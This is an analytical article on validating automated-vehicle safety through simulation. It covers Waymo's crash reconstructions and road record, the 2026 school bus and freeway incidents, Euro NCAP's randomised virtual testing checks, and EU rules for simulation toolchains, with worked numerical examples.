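Replacing the original driver with Waymo's car could have prevented a crash through timing alone. If that driver had been speeding, Waymo's car would have kept to the limit, reached the junction later and missed the other vehicle. The team therefore adjusted the timing so that the two vehicles would still collide if neither reacted. Waymo's car began each simulation too far away for its sensors to detect the other road user, and the software then drove as it normally would. The team ran each simulation five times and counted the worst result.

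In the simulations, the other road user never reacted, even if the real one had braked or swerved. Scanlon and colleagues call this generally conservative, because people often try to avoid a crash. That is reasonable if the driver would have braked, but one who swerved might have moved into the space Waymo's car was using to escape. The simulations also left out most of the surrounding traffic. On a real street, a van might have hidden the other vehicle, or a car close behind might have hit Waymo's car when it braked.

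| Driver replaced by Waymo's software | Simulations | Crash avoided | Crash less severe | Crash unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initiator | 52 | 52 | 0 | 0 |
| Responder | 39 | 32 | 4 | 3 |

The perfect score for initiators is weaker evidence than it looks, because much of it follows from the car obeying traffic rules, such as stopping at red lights, and staying in its lane. The crashes also include only mistakes that human drivers made. Scanlon and colleagues acknowledge that a driverless car may cause crashes in other ways, which this method cannot reveal.

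The responder results are better evidence of how the software handles danger. In the three unchanged crashes, another vehicle ran into the back of Waymo's car. In the four less severe ones, another driver turned left across its path at the last moment, and Waymo's car hit at a lower speed than the original driver had (13 mph instead of 39 in one case). It avoided the other 32 crashes, 20 of them without braking or swerving hard, so small errors in the simulation would probably not have changed those 20 results. It only narrowly avoided some of the other 12. The team simulated only one version of most crashes, although police evidence often leaves speeds and positions uncertain. The simulated sensors also always performed at about their average level.

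### Comparison with an attentive driver

The original drivers set a low standard, since police reported that many were impaired. In the 2022 follow-up *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues compared Waymo's software with a model of a sober driver who is always looking at the danger. They called the model NIEON, for "non-impaired, eyes on conflict", and noted that no real driver is so consistent.

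The model's response time comes from recordings of real drivers in crashes and near-crashes, and it is shorter when the danger develops quickly. The model then brakes, either in a straight line or while swerving, at up to 8.3 metres per second squared. Braking from 45 mph, it would need about 27 metres to stop. Each extra tenth of a second before braking would add 2 metres, so the chosen response time largely determines how hard the model is to outperform.

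Only 16 of the earlier simulations had required Waymo's car to brake or swerve hard. Waymo's software avoided 12 of those crashes and the model avoided 10. That difference could easily be due to chance, although the estimated risk of serious injury was lower with Waymo's software in every case.

The comparison covers only the emergency itself. The model starts with the speed and position that Waymo's software had already chosen, so it benefits if the software slowed down early. If the software had approached a junction too fast, the model would also have started too fast and might have crashed too.

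### The collision avoidance tests

Waymo used the same kind of model in a much larger set of tests before it removed the human drivers from its cars in San Francisco and central Phoenix. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) describes more than 13,000 scenarios in which another road user does something surprising. In one, a pedestrian jumps out of the back of a double-parked delivery truck. Slightly under half of the scenarios involve pedestrians or cyclists, and the rest vehicles.

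Waymo divided the scenarios into 35 groups. To pass, the software had to do at least as well as the attentive-driver model in every group, on both the number of collisions and the number likely to cause serious injury. It also had to do at least as well across all the vehicle scenarios combined and across all the pedestrian and cyclist scenarios combined, where Waymo gave the model a faster response. This prevented good results with cars from hiding poor results with cyclists. The software passed, but Kusano and colleagues did not publish the scores for each group.

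Waymo ran every scored test in simulation, though many used sensor data it had recorded on a test track. Drivers staged a safe version of an encounter, and engineers then changed the recorded positions or speeds to make it dangerous. Waymo used simulated sensor data for scenarios that were too fast to stage or needed something the track lacked, such as a tram.

To check the simulator, Waymo repeated about 70 scenarios on a track with the same software. The simulator had to produce at least as many collisions as occurred on the track. In most scenarios, the simulated car also had to be level with or ahead of the real one at the same moment, which would mean it had braked no earlier or harder. Kusano and colleagues report that the simulator gave a conservative estimate of the number of collisions, but they do not say whether it met the second condition.

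These are paired tests, but the conditions do not require the real and simulated results to match in each scenario. Suppose the real car hits the dummy only in scenarios 1 and 2, while the simulated car hits it only in scenarios 3, 4 and 5. The simulator has more collisions, so it meets the first condition, even though it missed both real collisions. Kusano and colleagues did not publish results for each scenario, so readers cannot tell whether this happened. The car also had to be able to hit its target safely, which limited the check to soft dummies, such as those representing pedestrians and cyclists. The check did not cover collisions with other vehicles, which are the subject of more than half the catalogue.

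Waymo also checked the catalogue against its own road tests. Whenever a human driver took over, engineers could simulate what the car would have done without the takeover. They reviewed 419 such simulated collisions in which another road user had made the surprising move, and 106 of them, or 25%, matched nothing in the catalogue. Many of these involved vehicles leaving parking spaces or driveways in unexpected ways. Waymo added scenarios to cover the missing events, but a gap that large suggests that others remained. Kusano and colleagues do not report a second measurement after the additions.

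A new version of Waymo's software braked earlier and harder for pedestrians than the previous one, which had driven close by them. The new version had more simulated collisions, but it still passed because its earlier braking changed when the attentive-driver model it was judged against began to react, and that model did worse too. Waymo judged the new behaviour to be more cautious and did no further testing. That may have been right, but the decision rested on engineers' judgement as well as on the score.

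Waymo did not weight the scenarios by how often they occur on the road, so the results could not be converted into a crash rate, and Kusano and colleagues did not try to do so. Waymo relied on other methods for sensor failures and unknown hazards, including analysis of possible faults and simulations based on its recorded driving.

### The driverless record

Waymo's early road record was partly simulated. It reported 47 collisions or other contacts from 6.1 million miles of driving in 2019, but only 18 had happened. The other 29 were simulations of what the car would have done if a human had not taken over. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020) describes one of these simulated contacts, in which a lorry failed to stop at a junction and the simulated car braked from 44 to 31 mph.

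The newer figures count only real crashes, on trips without a human driver. Waymo's safety page reports 0.67 crashes with an injury per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers. Over 271.3 million miles, that is about 182 crashes, 82% fewer than the 1,023 expected at the human rate. Waymo counts every crash in which its car was hit or hit something, regardless of fault.

The human figure comes from police crash records and estimates of the distance driven in the same cities. It covers passenger vehicles and leaves out freeways. Waymo adjusts it in two ways:

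- Its taxis spend more time in some districts than others, so the human rate gives more weight to the places where they drive most.
- Police never hear about an estimated 32% of injury crashes, so Waymo raises the human rate to include them.

Without the second adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.56 crashes per million miles, and the reduction would be smaller but still 74%. Waymo acknowledges that under-reporting may vary between cities and that no perfect comparison is available.

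The journalist Loupia (2026), in *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*, said that the method behind Waymo's figures calls for some caution, and the transport journalist Hawkins reported that some safety advocates considered an earlier release of the data incomplete. A study by the insurer-funded US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety gives the figures some outside support. According to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*, the study found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, over roughly 50 million miles. Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) presented Austin as an exception, but Waymo's own page gives 84% fewer injury crashes there. A conclusion about one city may therefore depend on which crashes and which human drivers the comparison includes.

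The standard on the road, the average human driver, is also lower than the one in the 2022 tests because that average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. A car could do much better than this average and still do worse than an attentive driver.

Deaths remain difficult to assess separately. Waymo's 271 million miles are just short of the 275 million that Kalra and Paddock calculated a fleet would need to drive without a death to show that it matched the national rate. Waymo groups deaths with serious injuries, and the reduction for the combined category is 95%, or about three crashes instead of 58.

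### Why the record does not test the simulations

The 2021 study and the road record both give a figure of 82%, but this is a coincidence. The study's figure is the share of responder simulations in which Waymo's software avoided a crash that had killed someone. The road figure is the reduction in injury crashes per mile, which also depends on how often the car gets into danger. The road data come from five metropolitan areas and many versions of the software, while the study used one version in one suburb.

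The types of crash offer a slightly better comparison. These are some of the injury crashes on Waymo's safety page.

| Type of crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at a junction | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| One vehicle running into the back of another | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
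| Motorcycle | 43 | 8 | −82% |

As in the simulations, Waymo's cars did very well with pedestrians and single-vehicle crashes, and least well in rear-end crashes. Rear-end crashes make up nearly half of Waymo's injury total, although these figures do not show which vehicle was in front. The similar pattern mildly supports the simulations, but it cannot show whether the simulator was right about any particular crash, because none of the Chandler crashes was repeated on the road with a Waymo car. If the simulator had wrongly passed several unusual left turns, the error would hardly affect a total of more than a thousand expected crashes.

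Engineers could test the simulator directly by rerunning crashes and near misses that Waymo's cars have had, using the software version each car was running at the time. They would check whether the simulated car crashed when the real one did. They would also need to include ordinary encounters, because a simulator that made every encounter end in a crash would reproduce all the real crashes. Waymo has the recordings and old software needed for this, but outside researchers have only the public crash reports.

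### School buses and freeway closures

In October 2025 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the American road-safety regulator, began investigating Waymo after a video showed one of its cars driving around a stopped school bus in Atlanta. American drivers must normally stop for a school bus with flashing red lights, because children may be crossing. The Austin school district then reported 19 cases of Waymo cars illegally passing its buses, including several after Waymo updated its software to fix the problem. Waymo issued a software recall that December.

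The collision avoidance tests, as Kusano and colleagues described them, could have missed such a mistake even if the catalogue had included a school bus. The tests measured collisions and likely serious injuries, so a car that drove past the bus without hitting anyone would have passed. Waymo had other tests for ordinary driving and traffic rules, but it is unclear from the 2022 description whether those included school buses.

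The freeway failures did not involve collisions either. On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near San Francisco, according to the Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). In another incident, a car tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo from the state's freeways on 11 November. The DMV said the cars had kept entering construction zones despite corrective measures, according to Paoletto's *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (2026).

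Waymo replied that nobody had been hurt on Route 101 and that it was working with the state to resume service. It also paused freeway rides elsewhere. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that this was the second time in 2026 that safety problems had halted the company's freeway rides in California.

Paoletto reported only that Waymo expands in stages, from closed-course trials to phased testing on public roads. The report did not specify whether the prior trials included construction closures or police traffic breaks. The ban does not prove that Waymo's simulator was inaccurate, because the DMV's stated reasons concerned what the cars did in service. The simulations may have left out such closures or misrepresented them, or they may have exposed the problem, but an attempted repair then failed.

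The ban is compatible with the 82% reduction in injury crashes, because the human benchmark excludes freeways and a car that enters a closure without hitting anything does not count as a crash. The 2022 test results also do not show how the cars handle freeway closures, since Waymo's ODD did not include freeways at the time. Assessing this kind of failure requires counting how often the cars encounter closures and how often they enter them.

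The restriction covers driverless testing as well as passenger service, according to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). Waymo therefore cannot use driverless trips on California freeways to show that it has fixed the problem, and will have to rely on evidence such as simulations, track tests, driving in other states or trips with a human ready to take over.

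### Sensor data from the Waymo World Model

Waymo can now create scenes that its cars have never recorded. In February 2026 it announced the Waymo World Model, a generative model based on Google DeepMind's Genie 3, which produces interactive virtual worlds. Waymo's version generates both camera images and lidar data. Engineers can specify how the car moves, change the road layout or other road users, or describe a scene in words. Waymo's examples included an elephant in the road and a tornado.

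This could make looking for faults much easier. An engineer could take a recording of a freeway, add a closure, and vary the cones, lighting and workers. If the simulated car drove into the closure, the engineer could stage something similar on a track to see whether the fault was real. A pass in simulation would be much weaker evidence until Waymo had shown that the generated data affect the software as real data would. Lambertenghi and colleagues point out that an image is still synthetic even if a model learned its appearance from real recordings. Kusano and colleagues said that heavy use of synthetic scenarios requires validated sensor simulation.

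The first check would use real drives left out of the model's training data. The model would recreate each scene, and engineers would run the same driving software on the real and generated data. They would compare when the software detected each object, what it decided and whether the car passed the test. The sample would need to include many real failures. If the generated version reproduced 60 out of 60 independent failures, engineers could be 95% confident that it would miss no more than about 5% of similar ones.

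The simulated data for the different sensors would also have to agree. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes multiple types of sensor as indispensable. If the camera image put a traffic cone half a metre from its position in the lidar data, the software might hesitate because of a conflict that a real cone would not cause. The cars also carry radar, so a test of the complete system would need matching radar data.

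Replaying a recorded drive is easier than simulating what would have happened if the car had acted differently. If the software brakes earlier than the recorded car did, the model has to show the same street from positions where no camera has been. It also has to keep track of a worker who disappears behind a truck and have the worker come out at a plausible time. Engineers could test this by driving the same staged scene on a track in two different ways, giving the model one recording and checking how well it predicts the other. Video models used to score robots need a similar check.

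The strangest scenes are the hardest to validate. Genie 3 may have learned what an elephant looks like from ordinary videos, but those videos contain no lidar data. Waymo trained its version to produce lidar using data from its own sensors, which have probably recorded few elephants. If so, the generated lidar is an extrapolation, and it could look realistic without matching the signal a real elephant would return. Engineers could measure a life-size model of an elephant on a track, but they could not do this for every scene the system can generate.

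The simulator may also share the car's blind spots. If Waymo's recordings contain few night-time closures, a driving system trained on them may recognise closures poorly, and a world model trained on the same recordings may generate only the familiar kinds. The car could then handle thousands of generated closures correctly and still drive into a real one. Recordings from other fleets, or closures designed by road crews who had not seen the training data, would be a more independent test.

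Even if the scenes were accurate, Waymo would still need real driving data to weight the results, as with any catalogue of scenarios. The simulations could also still miss rare events that nobody thought to request.

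## Euro NCAP: simulated results checked by random track tests

Since January 2026, Euro NCAP, which gives new cars up to five stars for safety, has let manufacturers use simulation to predict how well a car's emergency braking and lane-keeping systems will avoid crashes. It checks a random sample of the predictions on a track, so the manufacturer does not choose the tests, whereas Waymo chose the ones that checked its own simulator. Emergency braking and lane-keeping systems assist a human driver, so a good result supports a much narrower claim than one about a driverless car.

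Euro NCAP first used simulation to assess crash protection, starting with sled tests of far-side impacts, according to Klug, Ressi and colleagues in *Euro NCAP Virtual Testing in Frontal Impacts*. It extended simulation to crash avoidance as part of what it called its largest revision since 2009 (Euro NCAP, 2025). Under the stricter rules, three Chinese electric cars earned five stars at the first attempt, according to ntv's *Strengerer Euro-NCAP-Crashtest* (2026).

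Euro NCAP allows simulation mainly because there are so many tests. An engineer at the equipment maker AB Dynamics told Autonomous Vehicle International that the 2026 rules contain more than 1,200 scenarios. The test laboratory DEKRA estimated that a full-time team would need about six months to drive them all on a track, according to VBOX Automotive's *Why Euro NCAP Is Shifting the Rules of ADAS Testing*.

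### From prediction to score

Euro NCAP's *Crash Avoidance Frontal Collisions Protocol* (2026) lays out each scenario as a grid. In the grid for a car approaching a stationary car, each row is a speed, and each column is the part of the approaching car's front that would hit if it did not brake. The manufacturer predicts a colour for every cell. At 60 km/h, green means no impact, yellow an impact at up to 10 km/h, orange up to 20, brown up to 30, and red a faster one. Green earns full marks and red none. The grid has a standard range of basic tests and an extended range with more varied speeds and impact positions.

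A manufacturer can simulate these results or simply claim them without evidence. If it simulates them, Euro NCAP's *Safe Driving & Crash Avoidance Virtual Testing* (2025) requires this procedure:

1. The manufacturer compiles a dossier on its simulation, including the car model and sensors. It also compares simulated runs with its own physical tests. For the stationary-car scenario, it must compare certain marked cells and three to five others.
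2. It simulates every cell in the range it is claiming and sends Euro NCAP the predicted colours. It may not simulate some cells and merely claim the rest.
3. Euro NCAP picks cells at random. The manufacturer uploads the detailed simulation data for them, and a test laboratory drives them with a real car.
4. Euro NCAP compares the simulated and physical data.
5. If too few tests match, the manufacturer may be able to simulate them again.

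Most scenarios get three track tests from the standard range and two from the extended range. None comes from a red cell, where the simulation predicts the worst crashes, so the tests can reveal predictions that are too optimistic but not red predictions that are too pessimistic.

Each track test checks two things. The first is whether the car achieved the predicted colour, within a tolerance of 2 km/h on impact speed, which determines the points. If the car falls short, the manufacturer can usually pay for two more runs, and the car passes if it succeeds in both. With these extra runs, a car that achieves its colour in only half of all runs would pass 62.5% of the time.

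Euro NCAP also checks whether the simulated data match the physical data. If they don't, it rejects the simulation and scores the predictions as if the manufacturer had merely claimed them. In the standard range, which has three tests, a manufacturer with one correct colour keeps 33% of the points if the simulation is accepted and none if it is rejected. With two correct, it keeps 67% either way, and with three it keeps them all. In the extended range, which has two tests, a manufacturer with one correct colour keeps half the points if the simulation is accepted and none otherwise. A manufacturer whose colours are all correct therefore loses nothing for a poor simulator, and the rating depends more on the track tests than on the simulator.

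### How closely the data must match

Version 1.00 of the virtual testing protocol, from March 2025, appears to still be current. It gives the following limits in square brackets, which means Euro NCAP still has to confirm them with more data.

| Quantity | Straight-line scenarios | Turning scenarios | Crossing scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to collision when braking starts | ±0.2 s | ±0.2 s | ±0.25 s |
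| Time to collision at the warning | ±0.2 s | ±0.2 s | ±0.5 s |
| Remaining distance | ±1.0 m | No limit | No limit |
| Impact speed | ±1.0 m/s | ±1.0 m/s | ±1.0 m/s |
| Curve-matching score | At least 0.5 | At least 0.5 | At least 0.5 |

In the straight-line scenarios, time to collision is the distance to the other road user divided by the closing speed. To find when braking starts, Euro NCAP finds the first moment when the car slows at more than 3 metres per second squared, then goes back to when the deceleration passed 1 metre per second squared. However, the entry for this calculation in Euro NCAP's *Data Acquisition And Assessment Criteria Calculation* (2026) reads only "To be updated".

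The curve-matching score compares the car's simulated and real deceleration throughout braking. It follows the technical specification ISO/TS 18571, which rates the similarity of two curves from 0 to 1 based on their separation, timing, size and slope. Euro NCAP's *Crash Protection Virtual Testing* uses the same kind of score and refers to a publicly available program for calculating it.

Before calculating the score, Euro NCAP shifts the simulated curve so that braking starts at the same moment as in the track test. The score therefore measures how well the simulated braking matches the test, but not whether it starts at the right time. The separate limit on braking onset covers timing in the standard range. In the extended range only the curve score applies, so a simulated car that braked half a second late could still match perfectly.

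The next table applies the limits to two invented tests in which a car approaches a stationary car at 50 km/h.

| Test | Quantity | Simulation | Track | Error | Permitted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early braking | Time to collision when braking starts | 1.30 s | 1.15 s | −0.15 s | ±0.2 s |
| | Remaining distance | 6.0 m | 3.9 m | −2.1 m | ±1.0 m |
| | Impact speed | 0 | 0 | 0 | ±1.0 m/s |
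| Late braking | Time to collision when braking starts | 0.90 s | 0.88 s | −0.02 s | ±0.2 s |
| | Remaining distance | 0.4 m | 0 m | −0.4 m | ±1.0 m |
| | Impact speed | 0 | 0.9 m/s | +0.9 m/s | ±1.0 m/s |

In the first test, both cars stop with room to spare, so the predicted green is correct. The simulation still fails, because a car at 50 km/h travels 2.1 metres during a delay of 0.15 seconds. In the second test, every error is within its limit, but the real car hits the target at about 3 km/h, which is too fast to count as green even with the 2 km/h tolerance. Euro NCAP can therefore accept a simulation that wrongly predicts the car will avoid a collision.

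Simulators can miss these limits by a wide margin. In *Virtual Simulation Based Assessment of ADAS in Consumer Tests by openPASS*, Fahrenkrog, Hammouda and colleagues, most of whom worked for BMW, compared 22 simulated rear-end tests with two track runs of each. The simulation did well in the nine tests with a stationary car ahead, where the simulated and real cars both stopped about half a metre short. In nine others, the car ahead moved at a steady 20 km/h. Neither the simulated nor the real car hit it, but the smallest gap was about 2 metres in simulation and between 4 and 8 metres on the track.

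The simulation was least accurate in the four tests where the car ahead braked. In one, automatic braking started about 1 second before the expected collision in simulation, but 1.8 to 2 seconds before it on the track. Three of the four simulations ended in a collision, compared with one of the eight track runs.

Euro NCAP had not yet published its limits. Under those limits, all nine tests with the steadily moving car would probably have failed on remaining distance, which would have held the agreement rate to 59% even if the other 13 tests had matched. Fahrenkrog and colleagues suggested that the simulation's simplified braking software and idealised sensors might explain the differences in the hardest tests. They had not tuned the models for the comparison and thought better results were possible.

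They also argued that a rating programme should specify how accurate the results must be and leave the choice of vehicle and sensor models to manufacturers. Euro NCAP similarly sets few requirements for the models and judges them mainly by their results.

### What a small sample can detect

Euro NCAP sorts the scenarios into groups, such as turning and crossing. It accepts a simulation for a group if at least 75% of the track tests in that group meet the criteria. How informative this check is depends on the number of tests.

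Suppose a simulator matches reality in only 60% of cells, and Euro NCAP tests eight of them. Six must match. The chance of getting six, seven or eight matches is

28 × 0.6⁶ × 0.4² + 8 × 0.6⁷ × 0.4 + 0.6⁸ ≈ 0.209 + 0.090 + 0.017 ≈ 0.32

Euro NCAP would therefore accept this inadequate simulator about a third of the time. More tests would make this much less likely.

| Track tests | Matches needed | Chance of acceptance if 60% of cells match | If 75% match | If 90% match |
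|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 6 | 32% | 68% | 96% |
| 20 | 15 | 13% | 62% | 99% |
| 40 | 30 | 4% | 58% | More than 99% |

The figure of eight is only an illustration. Under the 2026 rules, a manufacturer that simulated every scenario in the straight-line group and predicted no red cells would face about 40 track tests, while one that simulated only one or two scenarios would face far fewer. The calculation also assumes that the tests are independent, which is as doubtful for neighbouring cells as for near-identical scenarios in a catalogue.

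Eight matches in eight tests would show with 95% confidence only that the simulator matches in more than about 69% of cells. The errors may also all be in the same direction. If the simulated car always stopped 0.8 metres further from the target than the real one, every test could meet the distance limit even though the simulator made the car look safer than it was.

### Why Euro NCAP chooses the tests last

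The stationary-car grid in the virtual testing protocol has 35 cells, one for each combination of five speeds and seven impact positions. Suppose the simulation is wrong in ten of them. A manufacturer that knew which ten could choose three other cells for the track tests, and all three results would match the simulation. If Euro NCAP draws three cells at random, there is a 65% chance that at least one of them is among the ten.

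Random selection also justifies the calculations above, because it lets Euro NCAP generalise from the tested cells to the rest of the grid. Tests chosen by the manufacturer would show only that the simulator works in those cells. The manufacturer must also commit to its predicted colours before it learns which cells Euro NCAP will test, so it cannot change the predictions for those cells afterwards.

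The same uncertainty discourages manufacturers from designing a car around a few known tests. Euro NCAP told CarExpert that it wanted to move away from "single point optimisations" (*Euro NCAP to stop automakers gaming crash tests with real world testing*). It defines a range of speeds and configurations and can test anywhere within that range, rather than announcing exact tests.

This order of events has two weak points. The manufacturer uploads its detailed simulation data after learning which cells Euro NCAP has picked, so it could first run those tests itself and adjust the model to match the results. Re-simulation is a bigger concern because the official track results exist by then, and a model adjusted to fit them has not predicted them. The protocol does not mention testing the adjusted model on newly drawn cells, although doing so would restore most of the value of the original check.

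### What perfect perception leaves out

The protocol allows simulations to assume "perfect perception", meaning that once the sensors classify an object, the braking software treats its presence as 100% certain. The simulated car therefore never loses track of a pedestrian in low sun or brakes for an object that isn't there. The simulated sensors must still have the same positions, viewing angles and range as the real ones, so a child behind a parked car stays hidden until the sensors have a view of her.

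This spares manufacturers from proving that their simulated camera and radar data are realistic, which is difficult for the reasons seen in the track comparisons. However, it means the simulation can support only the claim that the car brakes in time if it detects the pedestrian correctly. Suppose a car avoids 98% of collisions when its detection is correct, but in heavy rain it detects only 90% of pedestrians in time. It would then avoid about 88% of collisions in heavy rain, while the simulation would still give 98%.

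Euro NCAP's track tests use the car's real sensors, so a late detection can show up as late braking. But the tests use standard dummies and vehicle targets, which are probably easier to recognise than many real road users. Manufacturers must submit data from real driving to show that the system still works in rain, fog and low sun, with dirt on the sensors, and around people or vehicles of unusual appearance. The rules do not provide for track tests of these conditions, though Euro NCAP can order them for some other difficulties, such as darkness or glare from headlamps.

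Besides simplifying perception, the simulation can use braking software that is only "similar" to the car's and a motion model that leaves out details that do not matter in the scenario. The limits on timing, distance and impact speed should expose a serious difference in either, but only in the cells that Euro NCAP tests.

### Head-on collisions

For most scenarios, Euro NCAP may test a real car on the track, which can expose errors in the simulation. It does not normally stage the most dangerous scenarios, including all head-on collisions, because the moving targets have limits and a crash could injure people or damage equipment. For these, the manufacturer must instead provide evidence, from simulation or its own track tests, for cells that Euro NCAP picks at random.

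The head-on scenarios belong to the straight-line group, so Euro NCAP judges the simulator by its track tests of the group's other scenarios, in which the target is stationary or moving in the same direction as the car. Simulation can then be the only evidence that the car would brake for an oncoming vehicle. A simulator could match all of those track tests and still be wrong about when the car recognises an oncoming vehicle as a threat. Euro NCAP reserves the right to test any of the head-on scenarios physically, and it would learn more about head-on collisions from even a few such tests than from dozens more rear-end ones.

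## European and UN approval rules for simulation toolchains

Euro NCAP is voluntary, but a manufacturer cannot sell a vehicle in the European Union until a national authority has examined the model and granted type approval. For vehicles that drive unsupervised, the authority applies the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022). It covers vehicles that carry people or goods in a predefined area or on a predefined route, and cars that park themselves. Part 4 of its Annex III sets out when results from a simulation toolchain (the linked tools and models used for testing) may count as evidence.

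### What simulation may replace

Manufacturers may use simulation to support their safety case, especially for scenarios that are hard to stage on a track or find on the road. But approval cannot be based on simulation alone. The authority must conduct or witness a minimum set of physical tests, covering situations such as roundabouts, roadworks, crossing pedestrians and vehicles cutting in. It also chooses the speeds, targets and other settings, so the manufacturer cannot prepare only for a few known cases.

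Physical tests cover only a small part of what the vehicle must handle. The Commission suggests 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation as an indicative limit. By the formula Kalra and Paddock used for miles, showing with 95% confidence that a vehicle meets this limit would take about 30 million hours without a death. Most of these vehicles come under a small-series scheme, which allows 1,500 registrations of each type a year. A fleet of that size, running day and night, would take 2.3 years to accumulate those hours. Much of the evidence available to the authority when it decides on approval therefore has to come from simulation and analysis for situations between and beyond those physically tested.

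*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* added detailed rules for self-parking cars, as a step towards approving them in unlimited numbers. It left Part 4 unchanged.

### Five properties and the evidence for them

Part 4 uses the word "credibility" for the overall quality that a toolchain needs, and divides it into five properties.

| Property | What the authority needs to know | Example for a braking simulation |
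|---|---|---|
| Capability | What the toolchain can do, and the risks of relying on it | It can simulate emergency stops but not skids |
| Accuracy | How well it reproduces real data | Its stopping distances match track measurements |
| Correctness | Whether its data and algorithms are sound | Halving the time step does not change the result |
| Usability | What training and experience its users need | Users know which road surfaces it covers |
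| Fitness for purpose | Whether it suits the ODD and the assessment | It covers wet roads if the vehicle will drive on them |

The manufacturer collects several kinds of supporting evidence in a "simulation handbook". For management, it must store every version of the toolchain that produced data for approval and be able to trace each result to its version. For data pedigree, it records where its validation data came from, how good those data are and how it used data to calibrate the models. If a model contains random variation, engineers must be able to repeat a run exactly.

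The manufacturer must also show that the people who validate the toolchain and those who use it to test the vehicle are competent. The authority's role here is unclear. Under the text, it "may not substitute its judgment" on the team's expertise "with that of the manufacturer", which literally means that the authority must form its own view. But the preceding sentence bases the decision on the manufacturer's own demonstration, which suggests the drafters meant that the authority may not replace the manufacturer's judgment with its own.

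The analysis section of the handbook describes the toolchain's purpose, assumptions and limits. Verification then checks that the software correctly implements the intended model and identifies which inputs affect the result most. After validation, the last step is to estimate the uncertainty in the model's inputs, parameters and structure, and to calculate how much uncertainty this produces in the result. If the uncertainty in the result is large, the manufacturer must leave a safety margin.

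How much of this work a model needs depends on how badly people could be hurt if it is wrong and how much its results influence the vehicle's approval. Some models need the full assessment, some need none, and the assessor decides about the rest.

NASA-STD-7009, NASA's standard for models and simulations, takes a similar approach. Its current version covers data traceability, verification, validation, technical review and management, according to *Why Model Credibility Isn't Enough* (Barbedienne, Lanugue and colleagues, 2026). Part 4 does not cite the standard, but the two overlap and even share the unusual term "input pedigree", so the European framework probably derives from the NASA standard.

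### Who decides how close is close enough

The FAA and Euro NCAP publish numerical limits on the difference between simulation and reality, but Part 4 contains none. The manufacturer chooses which measures to compare, in which scenarios, and with what tolerance, and it must justify that the tolerance "is acceptable for the test objective".

The rules sensibly set no single limit, because they have to cover everything from a parking system to a city bus, and one limit would be too strict for some tests and too loose for others. However, the manufacturer has an interest in choosing a tolerance that its simulator can meet. Part 4 requires the manufacturer to choose the tolerance before validation, but not to give the authority the figure before seeing the results. Euro NCAP requires manufacturers to commit to their predictions first, and a similar step here would take little effort.

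Part 4 is also inconsistent about how far a validation result extends. The assessment is supposed to define the "envelope", or validated range, within which the toolchain may be used. Yet the validation scenarios must also be sufficient to ensure that the toolchain performs the same way in scenarios outside them. This extension is reasonable for a speed halfway between two tested speeds, but much harder to justify for a new kind of road user. The pedestrian tests in California showed that even neighbouring cases can turn out differently.

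### A simulated cut-in

The regulation does set numerical limits for the vehicle itself. If another road user cuts in, the vehicle must avoid a collision whenever the time to collision is at least

v / 2β + ρ + τ / 2

Here v is the closing speed, β the vehicle's maximum deceleration, ρ the delay before it starts emergency braking and τ the time its brakes take to reach full force. For a vehicle with belted passengers, the regulation sets β at 6 m/s², ρ at 0.1 seconds and τ at 0.3 seconds. The time to collision is measured from the moment the other road user is more than 30 cm into the lane, and the rule applies only if that road user was visible for at least 0.72 seconds before then.

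If a driverless taxi is travelling at 50 km/h and a car at 20 km/h moves into its lane, the closing speed is 30 km/h, or 8.33 metres per second, and the limit is 0.69 + 0.1 + 0.15 = 0.94 seconds. For a vehicle with standing passengers, who would fall if it braked hard, the assumed deceleration is only 2.4 metres per second squared and the limit rises to 1.90 seconds.

The manufacturer simulates a cut-in at 1.00 second, when the gap is 8.33 metres. The simulated taxi needs 7.87 metres to slow to the other car's speed, so it avoids a collision by 0.46 metres. The handbook would have to give the assessor roughly the following evidence. The measurements are invented.

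| Evidence | What the assessor would see |
|---|---|
| Purpose and importance | The test supports a claim about avoiding collisions, so the toolchain needs the full assessment |
| Version | The release of every tool and model, the computer used and a stored copy of the toolchain |
| Team | Training records for the engineers who validated the toolchain and those who ran the test |
| Data | Track recordings of braking, their sampling rate and noise, and the method used to calibrate the brake model |
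| Assumptions and limits | Dry asphalt only, and a car cutting in, not a motorcycle |
| Tolerance | A reason why the permitted timing error cannot reverse the result |
| Verification | Checks for coding and rounding errors |
| Sensitivity | An extra 0.05 seconds of delay uses up 0.42 metres of the gap, while braking 0.2 metres per second squared more weakly uses up 0.20 metres |
| Validation | Paired track runs comparing when braking starts, the speed throughout and the smallest gap |
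| Uncertainty | The real delay is between 0.10 and 0.16 seconds, and the real deceleration between 5.8 and 6.2 metres per second squared |

The conclusion changes in the last row, which combines the longest delay with the weakest braking. The taxi needs 8.57 metres and hits the other car at a relative speed of about 6 km/h. It can avoid only cut-ins with a time to collision of at least 1.03 seconds, so it may not meet the legal limit of 0.94. Part of the uncertainty comes from not knowing the delay exactly, and the manufacturer could reduce that part by measuring the delay more precisely. Measurement cannot reduce the natural variation between stops, so the manufacturer may have to make the taxi react sooner.

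The tolerance matters just as much. The simulated taxi had only 0.06 seconds to spare. If the manufacturer had adopted the 0.2-second tolerance that Euro NCAP allows for the start of braking in straight-line tests, the simulator could have met that tolerance and still given the wrong result.

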